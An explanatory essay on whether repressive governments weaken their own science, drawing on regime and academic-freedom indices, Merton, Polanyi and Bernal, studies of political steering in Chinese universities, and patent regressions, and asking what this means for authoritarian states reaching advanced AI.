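# Whether authoritarian states produce weaker science, and whether that keeps them from frontier technology and advanced AI

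## The argument and its terms

Historians, economists and political scientists have argued since the 1930s over whether repressive government weakens a country's science and, as a result, its technology. The record is mixed. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and launched the first artificial satellite in 1957. China tested its own bomb in 1964, and Chinese companies now release strong AI models. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006. Many people nevertheless believe that authoritarian states are bad at science. They reason that officials who can punish researchers for unwelcome results, or promote them for loyalty, will get worse research.

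An argument with three premises turns that belief into a forecast about AI:

1. Repressive governments damage their own science.
2. Frontier technology, meaning technology at the limit of what anyone can yet build, depends on strong science at home.
3. Advanced AI is a technology of that kind.

The conclusion is that repressive states will reach advanced AI late or not at all. People who make the argument usually name Nazi Germany as the exception.

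A reader can accept any one of these premises and reject the others. Repression might ruin a country's history and sociology departments but barely affect its mathematics, so the first premise could hold for universities in general but not for the fields that matter most for building machines. The second premise would be false if a government could buy, copy or steal what its own scientists could not discover. The third would be false if AI depended more on chips, electricity and money than on original research.

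### The strong and weak versions

The conclusion has a strong version, that repressive states cannot reach the frontier, and a weak version, that they reach it later or in fewer fields. People easily confuse the two, but the strong version requires much stronger premises. Home-grown science has to be indispensable to frontier technology, and repression has to damage that science badly enough, in the relevant fields, to keep the country from the frontier. The weak version requires only that good science helps and that repression does it some harm.

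A single clear counterexample can refute the strong version of the argument, at least as a claim about technology in general. The first satellite looks like one, since the Soviet Union, a one-party dictatorship, launched it in 1957. The Soviet atomic bomb is weaker evidence because the United States had shown four years earlier that such a weapon would work. Someone could still reply that AI is unlike rocketry and keep the strong version for AI alone.

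The weak version is hard to refute for a different reason. Almost any history fits it unless its defenders say how long the delay is or how many fewer fields are involved. The delay could be three months or thirty years, which would call for very different policies.

Physics Today's *Freedom and physics* (2014) concludes that physics can flourish without political freedom, but that it achieves less than it could where connections matter more than merit. The essay sets aside Nazi Germany because twelve years is barely enough for someone who started high school in 1933 to finish a doctorate. The Soviet Union lasted far longer, and eight physicists who had studied and done their prize-winning work there received Nobel Prizes. The essay also describes world-class researchers met on visits to China in 2008 and 2009, although Chinese scientists had told the journal *Science* that their system ran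 on political connections. Its conclusion is the weak version of the argument, which writers tend to reach once they look at cases. Testing it directly would require comparing the Soviet Union and China with freer versions of themselves, which nobody can observe, so the evidence has to come from indirect comparisons between countries, periods and fields.

### Authoritarian and totalitarian regimes

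An authoritarian regime is a government that limits speech and association and that voters cannot remove through free elections. A totalitarian regime is an authoritarian regime that also tries to control belief, work and private life through one ideology. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly treats totalitarianism as a kind of autocracy in which the state enforces the complete subservience of the whole population. The standard examples are Hitler's Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China.

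The distinction between totalitarian and authoritarian states matters because the most vivid stories of ruined science come from totalitarian periods, while most authoritarian governments today do not attempt that much control. Stalin's treatment of biologists is weak evidence about science in a Gulf monarchy that pays foreign professors well and mainly asks them to stay out of politics.

### How political scientists score regimes

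The best-known scores come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. V-Dem asks researchers who know a country well to rate specific features of its politics, such as media censorship or election violence. Typically five or more experts rate each feature, and a statistical model combines their ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Liberal Democracy Index covers the quality of elections, checks on the executive, the rule of law and civil liberties.

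V-Dem also sorts countries into four types: closed autocracies, electoral autocracies (which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair), electoral democracies and liberal democracies. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes China as a closed autocracy and Russia as an electoral autocracy, and moves the United States down from liberal to electoral democracy for 2025. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's principal investigators warn that the cut-off points between types are arbitrary, so two countries with different labels may be quite similar.

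A democracy score does not show how a government treats its universities. For that, researchers use the Academic Freedom Index, a yearly score from 0 to 1 that a team at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg produces with V-Dem. Academic freedom is scholars' freedom to choose problems, publish, teach and exchange results without political interference. The index's own definition, which Our World in Data's *Academic freedom index* (2026) reproduces, comes from a UNESCO recommendation of 1997 and adds the freedom to criticise one's own institution and to join professional bodies. Experts rate five things on a scale from 0 to 4:

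- freedom to research and teach
- freedom to exchange and publish results
- the autonomy of universities
- campus integrity, meaning the absence of surveillance and security violations on campus
- freedom of academic and cultural expression.

Experts differ in strictness, so one may give a country a 2 where another would give it a 3. The Academic Freedom Index team therefore has all its experts rate the same invented cases, and some also rate several countries. These common points of comparison let a statistical model estimate each rater's strictness and reliability and correct for both. The model produces a best estimate with a margin of uncertainty. When two countries' margins overlap, nobody can say with confidence which is freer.

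The table gives the latest scores, which are for the end of 2025. The democracy figures come from Nord and colleagues, and the academic freedom bands come from the Academic Freedom Index (2026). The American academic freedom score comes from *Academic Freedom Index*, an article in the Dutch university publication Erasmus Magazine.

| Country | Liberal Democracy Index | Rank among 179 | Academic Freedom Index |
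|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.78 | 15 | top 10–20% of countries |
| United States | 0.57 | 51 | 0.40; bottom 30–40% |
| Russia | 0.06 | 162 | bottom 10–20% |
| China | 0.04 | 171 | bottom 10% |

On the democracy index, the gap between Germany and China is too large for any plausible error to explain, but the gap between Russia and China is small enough to be noise.

The American figures are harder to interpret. V-Dem puts the United States between 0.51 and 0.62 on the Liberal Democracy Index, down from 0.75 in a single year. Its university autonomy score fell from 3.3 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 4. Erasmus Magazine points out that the American academic freedom score of 0.40 is lower than the score for the Netherlands under German occupation in the Second World War. That is hard to take at face value, and is a good reason to trust the index more for ranking countries in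 the same year than for comparing distant decades. Research also responds slowly to politics. American papers published in 2025 came from laboratories that governments and universities had built up over many years, most of which were much freer by the index's measure.

Democracy and academic freedom do not always go together. Burkina Faso is a closed autocracy with a Liberal Democracy score of 0.10, yet it is rated one band above the United States for academic freedom. Anyone defending the first premise therefore needs to specify which feature of authoritarian rule weakens science. If it is interference with universities, a dictatorship that leaves its physicists alone might escape most of the harm, but protecting universities will not be enough if the cause is censorship, closed borders or fear in society at large.

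The index also has gaps. It tracks interference by governments and other outsiders but mostly ignores crime. Nigeria is in the same band as Germany, although gangs in Nigeria have repeatedly abducted students and staff for ransom. Some scholars argue that the greater threat comes from inside universities, where colleagues who share the dominant outlook silence dissenters. The index team replies that where universities are more autonomous, individuals also tend to be freer to research and teach, and that the two ratings have a correlation of 0.91 across 179 countries. This only partly answers the objection, because the same pool of experts supplies both ratings, and a question about interference by outsiders may not pick up pressure from colleagues at all.

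### Science, engineering and frontier technology

Science is finding out how things work. Engineering is making things that work reliably and at a bearable cost, and a state can be good at it even if its science is mediocre. The atomic bomb needed both, but far more engineering than science. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in 1938 and published the result for anyone to read. Most of the money the United States then spent on the bomb went into enormous plants for producing uranium and plutonium.

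Frontier technology also differs from catch-up, which means adopting or improving what others have invented. A country that is catching up knows the technology is possible and often knows roughly how to build it. North Korea's 2006 nuclear test was catch-up, since it came six decades after the first American one. We can infer little from it about whether North Korean science could produce anything new.

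A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in the world at a given date. Developers need very large amounts of compute, or computing power from specialised chips, to train such models, and more to run them for users. Building one takes research ideas, engineering and a great deal of money, so the third premise is open to dispute.

### Measures of scientific quality

Scientific quality is how much research advances knowledge. Nobody can measure that directly, so studies of repression and science use indirect measures, and a country can score well on one and poorly on another.

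A paper's citation count is the number of later papers that refer to it. Researchers cite work they find worth mentioning, though sometimes only to criticise it or out of courtesy. Medical papers collect far more citations than mathematical ones, and new papers have had no time to collect any. Researchers also show home bias, which means they cite work from their own country more often than that country's share of research would predict. A country with a very large number of scientists can gain many citations this way without any improvement in its research.

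Many analysts prefer to count top 1% papers, the most cited hundredth of papers in the same field and year. This removes the unfairness between fields and between old and new papers, and it focuses on outstanding work, which is closer to the second premise. It does not remove home bias. Analysts must also decide whether to credit each country with the whole of an internationally co-authored paper or only a fraction of it, and that choice may affect the ranking.

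A country's share of the papers in a short list of selective journals reflects the judgement of editors and referees, and is available before citations accumulate. Its usefulness depends on which journals are listed. Most lists lean towards the natural sciences and towards journals with American or European editors. They also cover computer science poorly, because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences.

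Nobel Prizes recognize discoveries whose importance has survived years of scrutiny. Very few are awarded, no more than three people can share one, and no prize exists for mathematics, computing or engineering. They also come late. The 2024 physics prize, for example, rewarded work on neural networks from the 1980s. Nor is it always clear which country should get the credit. Andre Geim took his doctorate in the Soviet Union in 1987 and won the physics prize for work on graphene that he did in Manchester. Physics Today does not count him among its eight Soviet laureates, but a count by place of education would include him.

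Patents are closer to technology than to science, so they are useful for testing the second premise. A patent shows that someone claimed an invention and an examiner found it new, but not that the invention was any good. Where a government pays firms to file, patent counts rise even if firms invent no more than before. Patent counts also leave out methods that firms choose to keep secret.

Secrecy also distorts the other measures. Weapons laboratories publish little of their best work, and AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so published output can understate a country's ability in the technologies the argument is about.

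A country's size also complicates the argument. Average quality per paper or per scientist is the natural test of whether repression damages science, but reaching the frontier depends more on the total amount of excellent work in a few fields. A very large country can produce plenty of that with an unimpressive average, so the first premise could be true of a country that still has all the good science it needs.

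### Why the answer matters

Governments that see AI as a race want to know how close their rivals can get. If the strong version of the argument is right, a democracy can slow down to make its systems safer and give up little, because no dictatorship will overtake it. But slowing down could let an authoritarian rival take the lead if that rival is only months behind.

Another fear is a dictatorship that never ends. 80,000 Hours describes how a regime with much better AI than its rivals might defeat other states, crush resistance at home and pass on its goals after the dictator's death. Using a deliberately simplified calculation, it estimates the chance of such an outcome at below 1%. If the strong version of the argument is right, a worldwide dictatorship of this kind is less likely, since the regime would have to be ahead of everyone else. The people of a single large country would be less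 protected, because their rulers could entrench themselves with technology bought, copied or stolen from abroad, as 80,000 Hours also notes.

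## How repression can damage research

The main theories linking political freedom to good science date from the 1930s to the early 1960s, when Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union were the obvious cases to explain. These theories give reasons to believe the first premise of the argument, that repressive governments damage their own science, but they rely on examples and analogies. Economists have since measured some of the effects.

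### Theories of free science

The American sociologist Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, argued that science depends on four norms, which scientists absorb in training and enforce on each other:

- Universalism means judging a claim by the evidence, whatever the race, nationality or politics of the person making it. It also means that anyone with the talent can have a scientific career.
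- Communism here means common ownership. Scientists publish what they find, and others are free to use it.
- Disinterestedness does not require scientists to be unselfish. Expert colleagues check each other's results, so honesty is usually in a scientist's own interest.
- Organised scepticism means withholding belief until the evidence is in, even on matters that a church or government considers settled.

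Merton made the weak version of the argument. He asked which kind of society lets science come closest to its potential, and tentatively answered that a democratic one does. He did not claim that science can exist only in democracies. Louis XIV of France and Peter the Great of Russia both founded academies of science.

Merton's earlier essay, *Science and the Social Order* (1938), explains why dictatorships might be especially dangerous to science. Some people in any country are hostile to science. In a free country they are scattered and seldom act together, but a dictatorship "organizes, centralizes, and hence intensifies" their hostility (quoted in *Merton Redux*, Issues in Science and Technology). According to First Things' *Purity and objectivity*, the essay also treats the ideal of pure science as a barrier to outside control, because once scientists accept that their findings must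 serve religion, the economy or the state, other institutions can take control of their work.

From the 1970s onwards, sociologists who observed laboratories found scientists who were secretive about their results and attached to their own theories. If scientists in free countries often break the norms, broken norms alone cannot explain weaker science under dictatorships. Issues in Science and Technology, which describes this criticism, suggests reading the norms as advice on how to design institutions, for example by letting panels of scientists judge grant applications. On that reading, free and repressive countries differ in degree, and researchers have to measure how large the difference is.

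The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper thought criticism was essential in both politics and physics, because people learn by proposing ideas and letting others find the mistakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes the "open society" he favoured as one whose citizens and institutions share the critical attitude of natural science, which in turn helps the sciences flourish. A government that punishes critics loses this way of finding errors in its scientists' theories and its own plans.

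The Hungarian-born chemist Michael Polanyi worried more about central planning. On a visit to the Soviet Union in 1935, he met the Bolshevik leader Nikolai Bukharin, who saw no contradiction between comprehensive planning of science and a limited academic freedom, as Beddelem recounts. Polanyi (1962) answered that view in *The Republic of Science* with the analogy of a group trying to finish a giant jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each person works alone on a share of the pieces, they will make almost no progress, because few of the pieces in any one share fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group can do no better than that person could alone. They do best when they work in sight of each other and each watches for the next piece they can place. Published papers let scientists work this way, and Polanyi concluded that central direction would bring science "virtually to a standstill".

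Polanyi also thought that a planner could not choose research by its likely uses. On a BBC programme in January 1945, he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, although the first atomic bomb exploded that July.

Polanyi's jigsaw argument is strongest where nobody knows in advance what the result will look like. He deliberately left out industrial and government laboratories, where the goal is often clear from the start. A government that wants to copy a rival's bomb, for example, already knows what it is trying to build. Soviet successes are also hard to use as a test of the argument, because Polanyi credited them to scientists who had chosen their own problems.

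### The case for planned science

Many British scientists of the 1930s thought science suffered from too little planning. Tribune's *When Science Met Socialism* (2020) describes a network that ranged from moderates, who wanted scientists to have more say in public affairs, to radicals, who believed only socialist planning could put science to good social use. The journalist J. G. Crowther, an ally of the radicals, travelled to the Soviet Union seven times.

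The best-known radical was the crystallographer J. D. Bernal, a member of the Communist Party. In *The Social Function of Science*, Bernal (1938) argued that hunger and most disease persisted only because of outdated political and economic systems, which also deprived useful research of money. He thought capitalism had helped science get started, but that science could not fully serve humanity until society took conscious control of its own development. Merton saw part of the same problem in patents, which are hard to reconcile with common ownership of knowledge because they let an inventor stop others from using a discovery.

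Bernal describes how scientists work together much as Polanyi does. He says they collaborate willingly, each building on what others have done, and he writes, "Not orders, but advice, determine action." Bernal took this cooperation as a model for a planned society, while Polanyi thought planning would destroy it. In his essay, Bernal does not explain what would keep advice from turning into orders once a single party controlled every job and grant.

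His case is stronger on money. Governments can fund research that no company would, and keep funding it for decades. Polanyi did not object to public money as long as scientific merit decided who received it. A dictatorship that paid its physicists well and let them choose their own problems would give both men most of what they asked for.

### Loss of people

Governments lose scientists by dismissing, jailing or killing them, and by giving others a reason to leave. The German dismissals of 1933 are the best-known example. A country that expels a leading scientist loses that person's future papers and their contribution to other people's research. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, summarise earlier studies showing that star scientists affect the output of their co-authors, attract other good researchers to their universities and train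 doctoral students. One of these studies found that people matter more to scientific output than buildings and equipment do, so a government cannot easily repair the damage from a purge by paying for new laboratories. However, star scientists do not seem to raise the output of other colleagues in their department.

Some of the damage appears years later, because the students a dismissed professor would have trained never start their careers. A short-lived regime may fall before anyone can measure this damage.

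Rulers can limit the damage to research by choosing whom to persecute. During Mao's Cultural Revolution (1966 to 1976), Chinese scholars in the humanities and social sciences were persecuted more than scientists and engineers, according to research by Wang and Kung that *Power and the Direction of Research* (Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou, 2022) builds on. Rulers can also recruit researchers from abroad. *Challenges to China's Academic STEM Research Ecosystem* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2021) counts about a dozen Chinese programmes that offer money to those who return. Some 5.2 million Chinese had studied in other countries by 2017, and Chinese researchers who had studied or worked abroad wrote papers with more impact than those who had not. But such recruitment works only while researchers are free to leave and willing to come back.

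Democracies can drive people away too. The estimated number of Chinese students working towards science and engineering doctorates in the United States fell from 40,000 in 2016 to 35,600 in 2018–19. Han and colleagues think the Trump administration's restrictions on Chinese students may be the reason.

### Ideology as the judge of truth

When a government decides which theories are true, it does much of the damage through ordinary decisions about publishing and hiring. Officials endorse a doctrine, editors stop printing papers that contradict it, and universities hire its supporters. Students then learn the doctrine from them, and after some years few people remain who could show it is wrong. The standard example is the Soviet suppression of genetics under the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, which lasted 25 years by Polanyi's count.

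Merton collected some of the justifications. Supporters of the Nazis claimed that "Aryan" science was realistic and everyone else's was dogmatic. A Soviet editorial of 1948, which Merton quoted in a later note, called science "national in form and class in content". Merton replied that nationality may influence which problems scientists find interesting, but not whether their answers are correct. For example, the Haber process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser and explosives, works regardless of its inventor's ancestry.

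That reply also suggests why the damage might stay limited. A ruler who needs ammonia has a good reason to leave chemists alone, and official ideologies contain little about fluid dynamics. Acemoglu and colleagues found 38 cases after 2013 in which Chinese universities removed academics over politics, typically for criticising the government in public. Only three involved natural scientists. Ideology can still affect a useful field whose subject matter is politically sensitive, such as language models, which can answer questions about the government.

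Free countries have orthodoxies as well. Polanyi admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work, but thought this was justified because it keeps out cranks. He recalled that physicists ignored a series of experiments that Lord Rayleigh published in 1947 because the results seemed impossible, and he thought they missed nothing by doing so. But scientific opinion comes from many specialists, each of whom can judge the fields next to their own, rather than from a single person or office, and it can change. Physicists took eleven years to accept Max Planck's quantum theory, and thirty years after that they ranked him almost with Newton. When a government enforces a doctrine in every journal and university, dissenters have nowhere to go except abroad.

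Elected governments also interfere with research. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, staff at the US National Institutes of Health have described with alarm how the administration cancelled peer-reviewed grants that mentioned race, gender or sexual orientation. But Congress largely kept up the agency's funding for 2026 after the administration tried to cut it, a check that one-party states lack because they have no independent legislature.

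### Isolation from foreign work

Polanyi asked readers to imagine every scientist working in complete isolation. They could keep working for a while on the problems they already had, but they would not hear of the new results that lead to new problems, and progress would stop. The First World War partly isolated scientists in this way.

After 1914, scientists in the Allied countries, which included Britain, France and later the United States, lost most of their contact with scientists in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. Foreign journals arrived very late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only scientists from their own side. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their former enemies. To measure the consequences, Iaria and colleagues compiled worldwide lists of university scientists and collected the papers that 160 leading journals published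 between 1900 and 1930.

The share of citations that went to recent work from the opposing camp fell by about 85%. Scientists more likely didn't know about the newer work than refused to credit the enemy, since citations to the enemy's prewar papers did not show the same fall.

Iaria and colleagues then compared fields that had relied on top research from the other camp, such as American biochemistry, with fields that had relied on top research from home, such as American biology. After 1914, American biochemists' output in leading journals fell by about 30% compared with that of American biologists. Scientists in the fields that lost contact also produced less research of the kind that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in American patents. The patent finding bears on the second premise because it links lost contact to later technology.

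Wartime disruption is a less likely explanation because the biochemists and biologists lived in the same country, and because the result held after Iaria and colleagues dropped chemists, who did the most weapons work, and allowed for shocks to a particular field on one side of the war. In absolute terms, the output of scientists with above-average productivity fell 5 to 15 times as much as that of the rest. A field's dependence on the most cited 1% of papers mattered at least twice as much as its dependence on the top 3%, so most of the benefit seems to come from access to a very small body of work.

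A war and a boycott caused this isolation, so the study cannot show how often repressive governments cut off their own scientists. Some certainly have. Publishers in Communist countries translated few Western books during the Cold War, and many more after the Soviet Union collapsed. But a dictatorship can censor newspapers and still let its scientists read foreign journals and study abroad. More than 370,000 Chinese students were in the United States in 2019–20, according to Han and colleagues. Other governments can also isolate a country that would prefer to stay in contact, and both sides then lose, as the American biochemists did. Isolation does less harm to a country that already does much of the world's best research, because more of what its scientists need is at home.

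### Superiors who steer research

Economists have long studied how political power affects the use of resources, but have paid less attention to power inside universities. Jia (2021), in *Power and publications in Chinese academia*, suggests that they may have assumed universities allocate resources on merit. In China, department heads control money, promotions and dismissals, and each department also has a Communist Party secretary with comparable power. Researchers who want a career therefore have a reason to study whatever their department head studies, even if it does not suit their talents.

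Acemoglu and colleagues tested whether this happens. They collected the publications of about 42,000 social scientists at 109 leading Chinese universities from 1990 to 2019 and compared the wording of their abstracts with those of their department heads. They gave each word in an abstract a weight:

weight = (times the word appears in the abstract) × log(1 / share of all abstracts that contain the word)

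A word that appears in every abstract gets a weight of zero, and a rare technical term gets a high one. To compare two abstracts, they multiplied each word's weight in one by its weight in the other and added up the results. A researcher's score for a given year was the highest similarity between any paper the researcher published that year and any paper the leader had published by then. They followed the scores from three years before a new leader took office to four years after.

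Similarity did not rise before the new leader arrived. It rose by about 7% almost immediately afterward and stayed higher for at least four years. Acemoglu and colleagues consider this increase large because it equals 81% of the usual similarity between two department members who do not write papers together.

Researchers do not seem to have moved towards new leaders' topics merely because they took each appointment as a sign of which topics were promising. If they had, they should also have moved towards the topics of new heads of the same discipline at other universities, or of winners of a leading national award for scholars, but they did neither. Party secretaries had about three times the influence of academic heads, although that estimate is noisy and covers only secretaries who had published research. Leaders with weak publication records also had more influence than leaders with strong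 ones.

The effect on quality depended on how the new leader compared with the old one. When a less productive leader replaced a more productive one, citations to the department's papers fell by 19.7% on average. The opposite change raised them by 7.6%, and a change between leaders of similar standing had no effect. Citations changed only for the papers closest to the leader's interests.

These percentages do not measure the total harm from political control, because every researcher in the study always had a leader, and Acemoglu and colleagues could not compare steered research with unsteered research. The improvement under stronger leaders gives Bernal some support, since a capable superior can apparently steer a department somewhere useful. But the effect turned negative for researchers who went through several such changes of leader, perhaps because repeatedly changing direction disrupts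 their work.

Deans also seem to use their power to publish more themselves. Jia, Nie and Xiao (2019), in *Power and Publications in Chinese Academia*, followed deans of economics schools and found that the position added 0.7 articles a year to their output. The extra papers had co-authors at the dean's own university and were more likely to fall outside the dean's earlier field. The effect was smaller at top universities and in leading journals, so the departments closest to the research frontier may suffer least.

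Neither study covers the natural sciences. In a 2021 draft, *Political Pressure and the Direction of Research*, Acemoglu, Yang and Zhou planned to add science and engineering, but the 2022 version still covers only social science. Han and colleagues describe the nearest substitute, a 2015 survey of 731 science and engineering academics at China's top 25 universities. In it, 31% complained of excessive interference by government or administrators, including pressure to work in areas others had chosen and oversight by officials who did not understand the research. A third complained about funding, and nine in ten of those said personal connections played a key part in winning it. The survey shows that the problem extends beyond social science, but it does not measure how much research the problem damages.

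Patronage and fashion also exist in free countries. American professors court their department heads and write grant applications on popular subjects. Acemoglu and colleagues looked for the same shift towards new leaders in 17 social science departments in Singapore and found none. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, but its universities follow British and American models. The result suggests that the rules inside universities may matter more than the type of regime, although 17 departments in one small country cannot settle the question.

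### Fear of reporting failure

People who expect punishment for bad news have a reason to hide it. For example, a laboratory might report that a failing project is on schedule. The ministry passes the report upwards, and the government keeps funding the project. Popper's point about criticism applies here, because people cannot correct a mistake they don't know about. Merton thought fraud was rare in science because experts check each other's results, but frightened experts are likely to check less.

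Concealment is hard to measure. The closest test, by Acemoglu and colleagues, uses the 38 political dismissals in China, though it measures conformity rather than the hiding of failed experiments. After a university removed someone, researchers there, in all disciplines, moved further towards the interests of new leaders, and the loss of citations grew. This suggests that one dismissal can frighten many people, but universities that dismiss critics may also be tightening control in other ways. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that researchers respond more strongly to new leaders today in disciplines that had more persecution in the Cultural Revolution. That evidence is weaker, since chance alone would produce a link this strong about one time in ten.

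Researchers can also avoid failure by taking no risks. In the survey that Han and colleagues describe, the most common complaint, made by 37% of respondents, was that the Chinese system rewarded quick results and numbers of papers. In later interviews, academics told Han and colleagues that publication targets in their contracts often limited them to short-term work. Western academics face this pressure too, and fear of political superiors also exists outside dictatorships. A suspended official at the National Institutes of Health described a "culture of fear" there, according to Issues in Science and Technology.

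Rulers can protect themselves from being misled when a test gives a quick and obvious answer, such as whether a rocket reaches orbit. Officials can hide poor results much more easily when the results take years to appear, or when the officials compile the figures themselves, as with crop yields.

### What to look for in the historical record

Repressive governments often purge universities, impose a doctrine and close borders at the same time. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a fall in a country's total research output which policy did the harm, but where and when the damage occurred can help them work it out.

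| Possible cause | Where research should suffer most | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of people | Fields and universities that lost scientists, then their co-authors and students, for decades | Purged fields recover quickly without new recruits |
| Ideology | Subjects on which the official doctrine takes a position | Mathematics and engineering decline as much as genetics or history |
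| Isolation | Fields that relied on the best foreign work, and the strongest scientists in them | Fields that relied on research at home decline just as much |
| Steering by superiors | Departments with powerful but undistinguished heads | Quality falls equally under strong and weak heads |
| Fear of reporting failure | Projects whose failure is slow to appear or easy to hide | Rocket and weapons programmes do as badly as farming |

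All five causes should damage some fields more than others, and a government could offset some of the damage by spending more. If a country's research is weak in every field, the reason may be poverty rather than repression, so a fair comparison between free and repressive countries has to account for income and research spending.

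## Whether freer countries do better science

On simple comparisons, freer countries do better. An article on the London School of Economics blog found clearly lower innovation scores in non-democracies, although China and Vietnam scored well above the pattern and some poorer democracies, such as India and Indonesia, did not score well. But Ioannidis and Baas report in *Most science is published from countries lacking in democracy* that full democracies published only 22% of the 2024 papers in the Scopus database. That share is low partly because China is so large, and partly because their strict scale rates the United States as a flawed democracy.

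Neither comparison shows how freedom affects science. Switzerland, for example, is rich, free and strong in research, while Chad is none of these. Wealth alone could explain the pattern, since rich countries can pay for laboratories and seldom lose their democracies. Strong research could also lead to freedom, because a government whose economy depends on research has a reason to leave its universities alone.

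### How the studies work

Economists try to get round these problems by following many countries over many years. They call such a data set a panel, and each row in it describes one country in one year. They then estimate an equation like this one:

log(patents) = β × freedom + country constant + year constant + error

The country constant absorbs whatever stays the same about a country, such as its geography, and the year constant absorbs whatever affects every country at once, such as a worldwide recession. Economists call these constants fixed effects. With them in the equation, β depends only on changes within countries. Suppose country A becomes freer and its patents rise by 50%, while freedom in country B stays the same and its patents rise by 20%. Since 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, the estimated effect of A's new freedom is a 25% increase in patents.

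A country whose freedom never changes adds almost nothing to the estimate of β. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) notes that the democracy measure never changed for 75 of the 148 countries in a 2019 study of democracy and economic growth by Acemoglu and others. The 2019 result describes the average effect in countries where the measure did change, and China was not one of them. Academic freedom scores vary more, because they can rise or fall under the same regime.

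Fixed effects also cannot remove the influence of other things that change at the same time as freedom. Eastern European countries became freer around 1990 just as their economies collapsed, which could hide a benefit of freedom to science. South Korea became rich and democratic in the same decades, which could make the benefit look larger than it is.

Researchers have two further tools, a lag and an instrument. Using a lag, the simpler method, means comparing freedom in one year with patents several years later. This allows for the time research takes, and later patents cannot have caused earlier freedom. An instrument is something that changes freedom and affects science only through freedom. Researchers use it to predict each country's freedom, then test whether higher predicted freedom goes with more patents. If the instrument affects science by some other route, the result is wrong,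 and researchers usually cannot detect the mistake from statistics alone.

### Academic freedom and patents

*Academic freedom and innovation* (Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of academic freedom. It combines the Academic Freedom Index with patent records for 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. A rise in academic freedom of one standard deviation, a measure of typical spread, went with 41% more patent applications two years later. It also went with 29% more citations to a country's patents five years later, even when the number of patents was the same. This is a big rise, since the paper's figures imply that one standard deviation is about 0.32 on the index's scale from 0 to 1.

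The result held up in several checks. Adding income, population and migration to the equation reduced the estimate from 41% to about 32%. Old patent records are patchy, and Audretsch and colleagues had counted missing records as zero patents, but the estimate was still about 36% when they used only the years after 1980.

Their most relevant check for the argument about frontier technology splits the countries by how much they patent. Among the 25 countries with the most patents, one standard deviation more academic freedom went with about 115% more patent applications, but among countries outside the top 75 it went with slightly fewer. Academic freedom can't improve research much in a country that does hardly any.

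They also tested the index's five components separately. Each was associated with more patents, but the components are so closely correlated that the study cannot show whether, for example, university autonomy matters more than freedom from surveillance on campus.

The estimate is almost the same for patents filed in the same year as for patents filed four years later, yet a freer university could hardly produce 40% more patents at once. The two estimates are probably similar because academic freedom changes slowly. A country's score this year is close to its score a few years ago, so comparing the estimates can't show much about how long any effect takes. The margins of error are probably too narrow as well, because the study does not seem to allow for the similarity between one year and the next in the same country. Ten years of data from Denmark, for example, provide less evidence than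 ten independent observations would.

Whether the 41% is a causal effect depends on the instruments. Audretsch and colleagues used four:

- the country's level of liberal democracy five years earlier
- its accumulated democracy over the previous ten years
- its academic freedom five years earlier
- its accumulated academic freedom over the previous ten years.

These gave increases of between 37% and 61%. The two democracy instruments predict academic freedom well, and *Political institutions and academic freedom* (Berggren and Bjørnskov, 2022) also found that democracy raises it. But the instruments are valid only if democracy affects patents only through academic freedom, which is hard to believe, since democracies may also have better courts, a freer press and more open trade.

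Audretsch and colleagues acknowledge the problem but defend their choice by citing an earlier finding that democracy has no direct effect on innovation. That finding undermines their own result. The earlier study could not have controlled for academic freedom, because the index did not yet exist. If democracy raises academic freedom, and academic freedom raises patents, the study should have found that democracy raises patents too.

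One of their own checks shows how badly the method can go wrong. They replaced the experts' ratings with a record of whether a country's constitution protects academic freedom. With democracy as the instrument, the estimate implies that such a clause multiplies patent applications about eighteenfold, far more than any clause could. The estimate is this large because the method counts all of democracy's effects on patents as effects of whichever variable the researchers place between the two.

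The instruments that use past academic freedom make it less likely that patents caused the freedom, but they don't rule out a common cause. Industrialisation or a competent government could have raised academic freedom five years ago and still be raising patents today. The 41% figure is therefore better evidence that academic freedom and patents rise together within countries than that one causes the other.

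### Democracy and patents

Studies of democracy itself disagree. *Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) used data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010 to test Karl Popper's hypothesis that democracy promotes innovation. Democracies produced more innovation than autocracies. But when the study compared countries that became democratic with countries that did not, it found no direct benefit for the number of patents, their citations or their originality.

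Wang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, tested the same hypothesis on 132 countries from 1980 to 2017 and found that democracy does promote innovation. They counted applications for patents and trademarks. Trademarks protect names and logos, so they are weak evidence about science. According to Whetsell (2022), in *Democratic governance and international research collaboration*, poorer countries gained most, which would make the result less relevant to countries near the technological frontier.

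The method may matter more than the sample. Wang and colleagues used the generalised method of moments, which typically uses a variable's past values as instruments. It works poorly when a variable stays the same for decades and then jumps, as democracy scores often do. Academic freedom also changes this way, and when Berggren and Bjørnskov (2021) tried the method on it in *Academic Freedom, Institutions and Productivity*, they found the results too noisy to use.

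Yoon, Boudreaux and Kim (2024), in *Connecting the dots between democracy and innovation*, tried to explain the conflict. They suspected that democracy helps innovation indirectly, by freeing markets or information, and tested both routes using US patents granted to inventors from 121 countries between 2000 and 2010. Only the information route seemed to matter. If a firmly autocratic country became a firmly democratic one, greater press freedom would raise its patents by about 6%.

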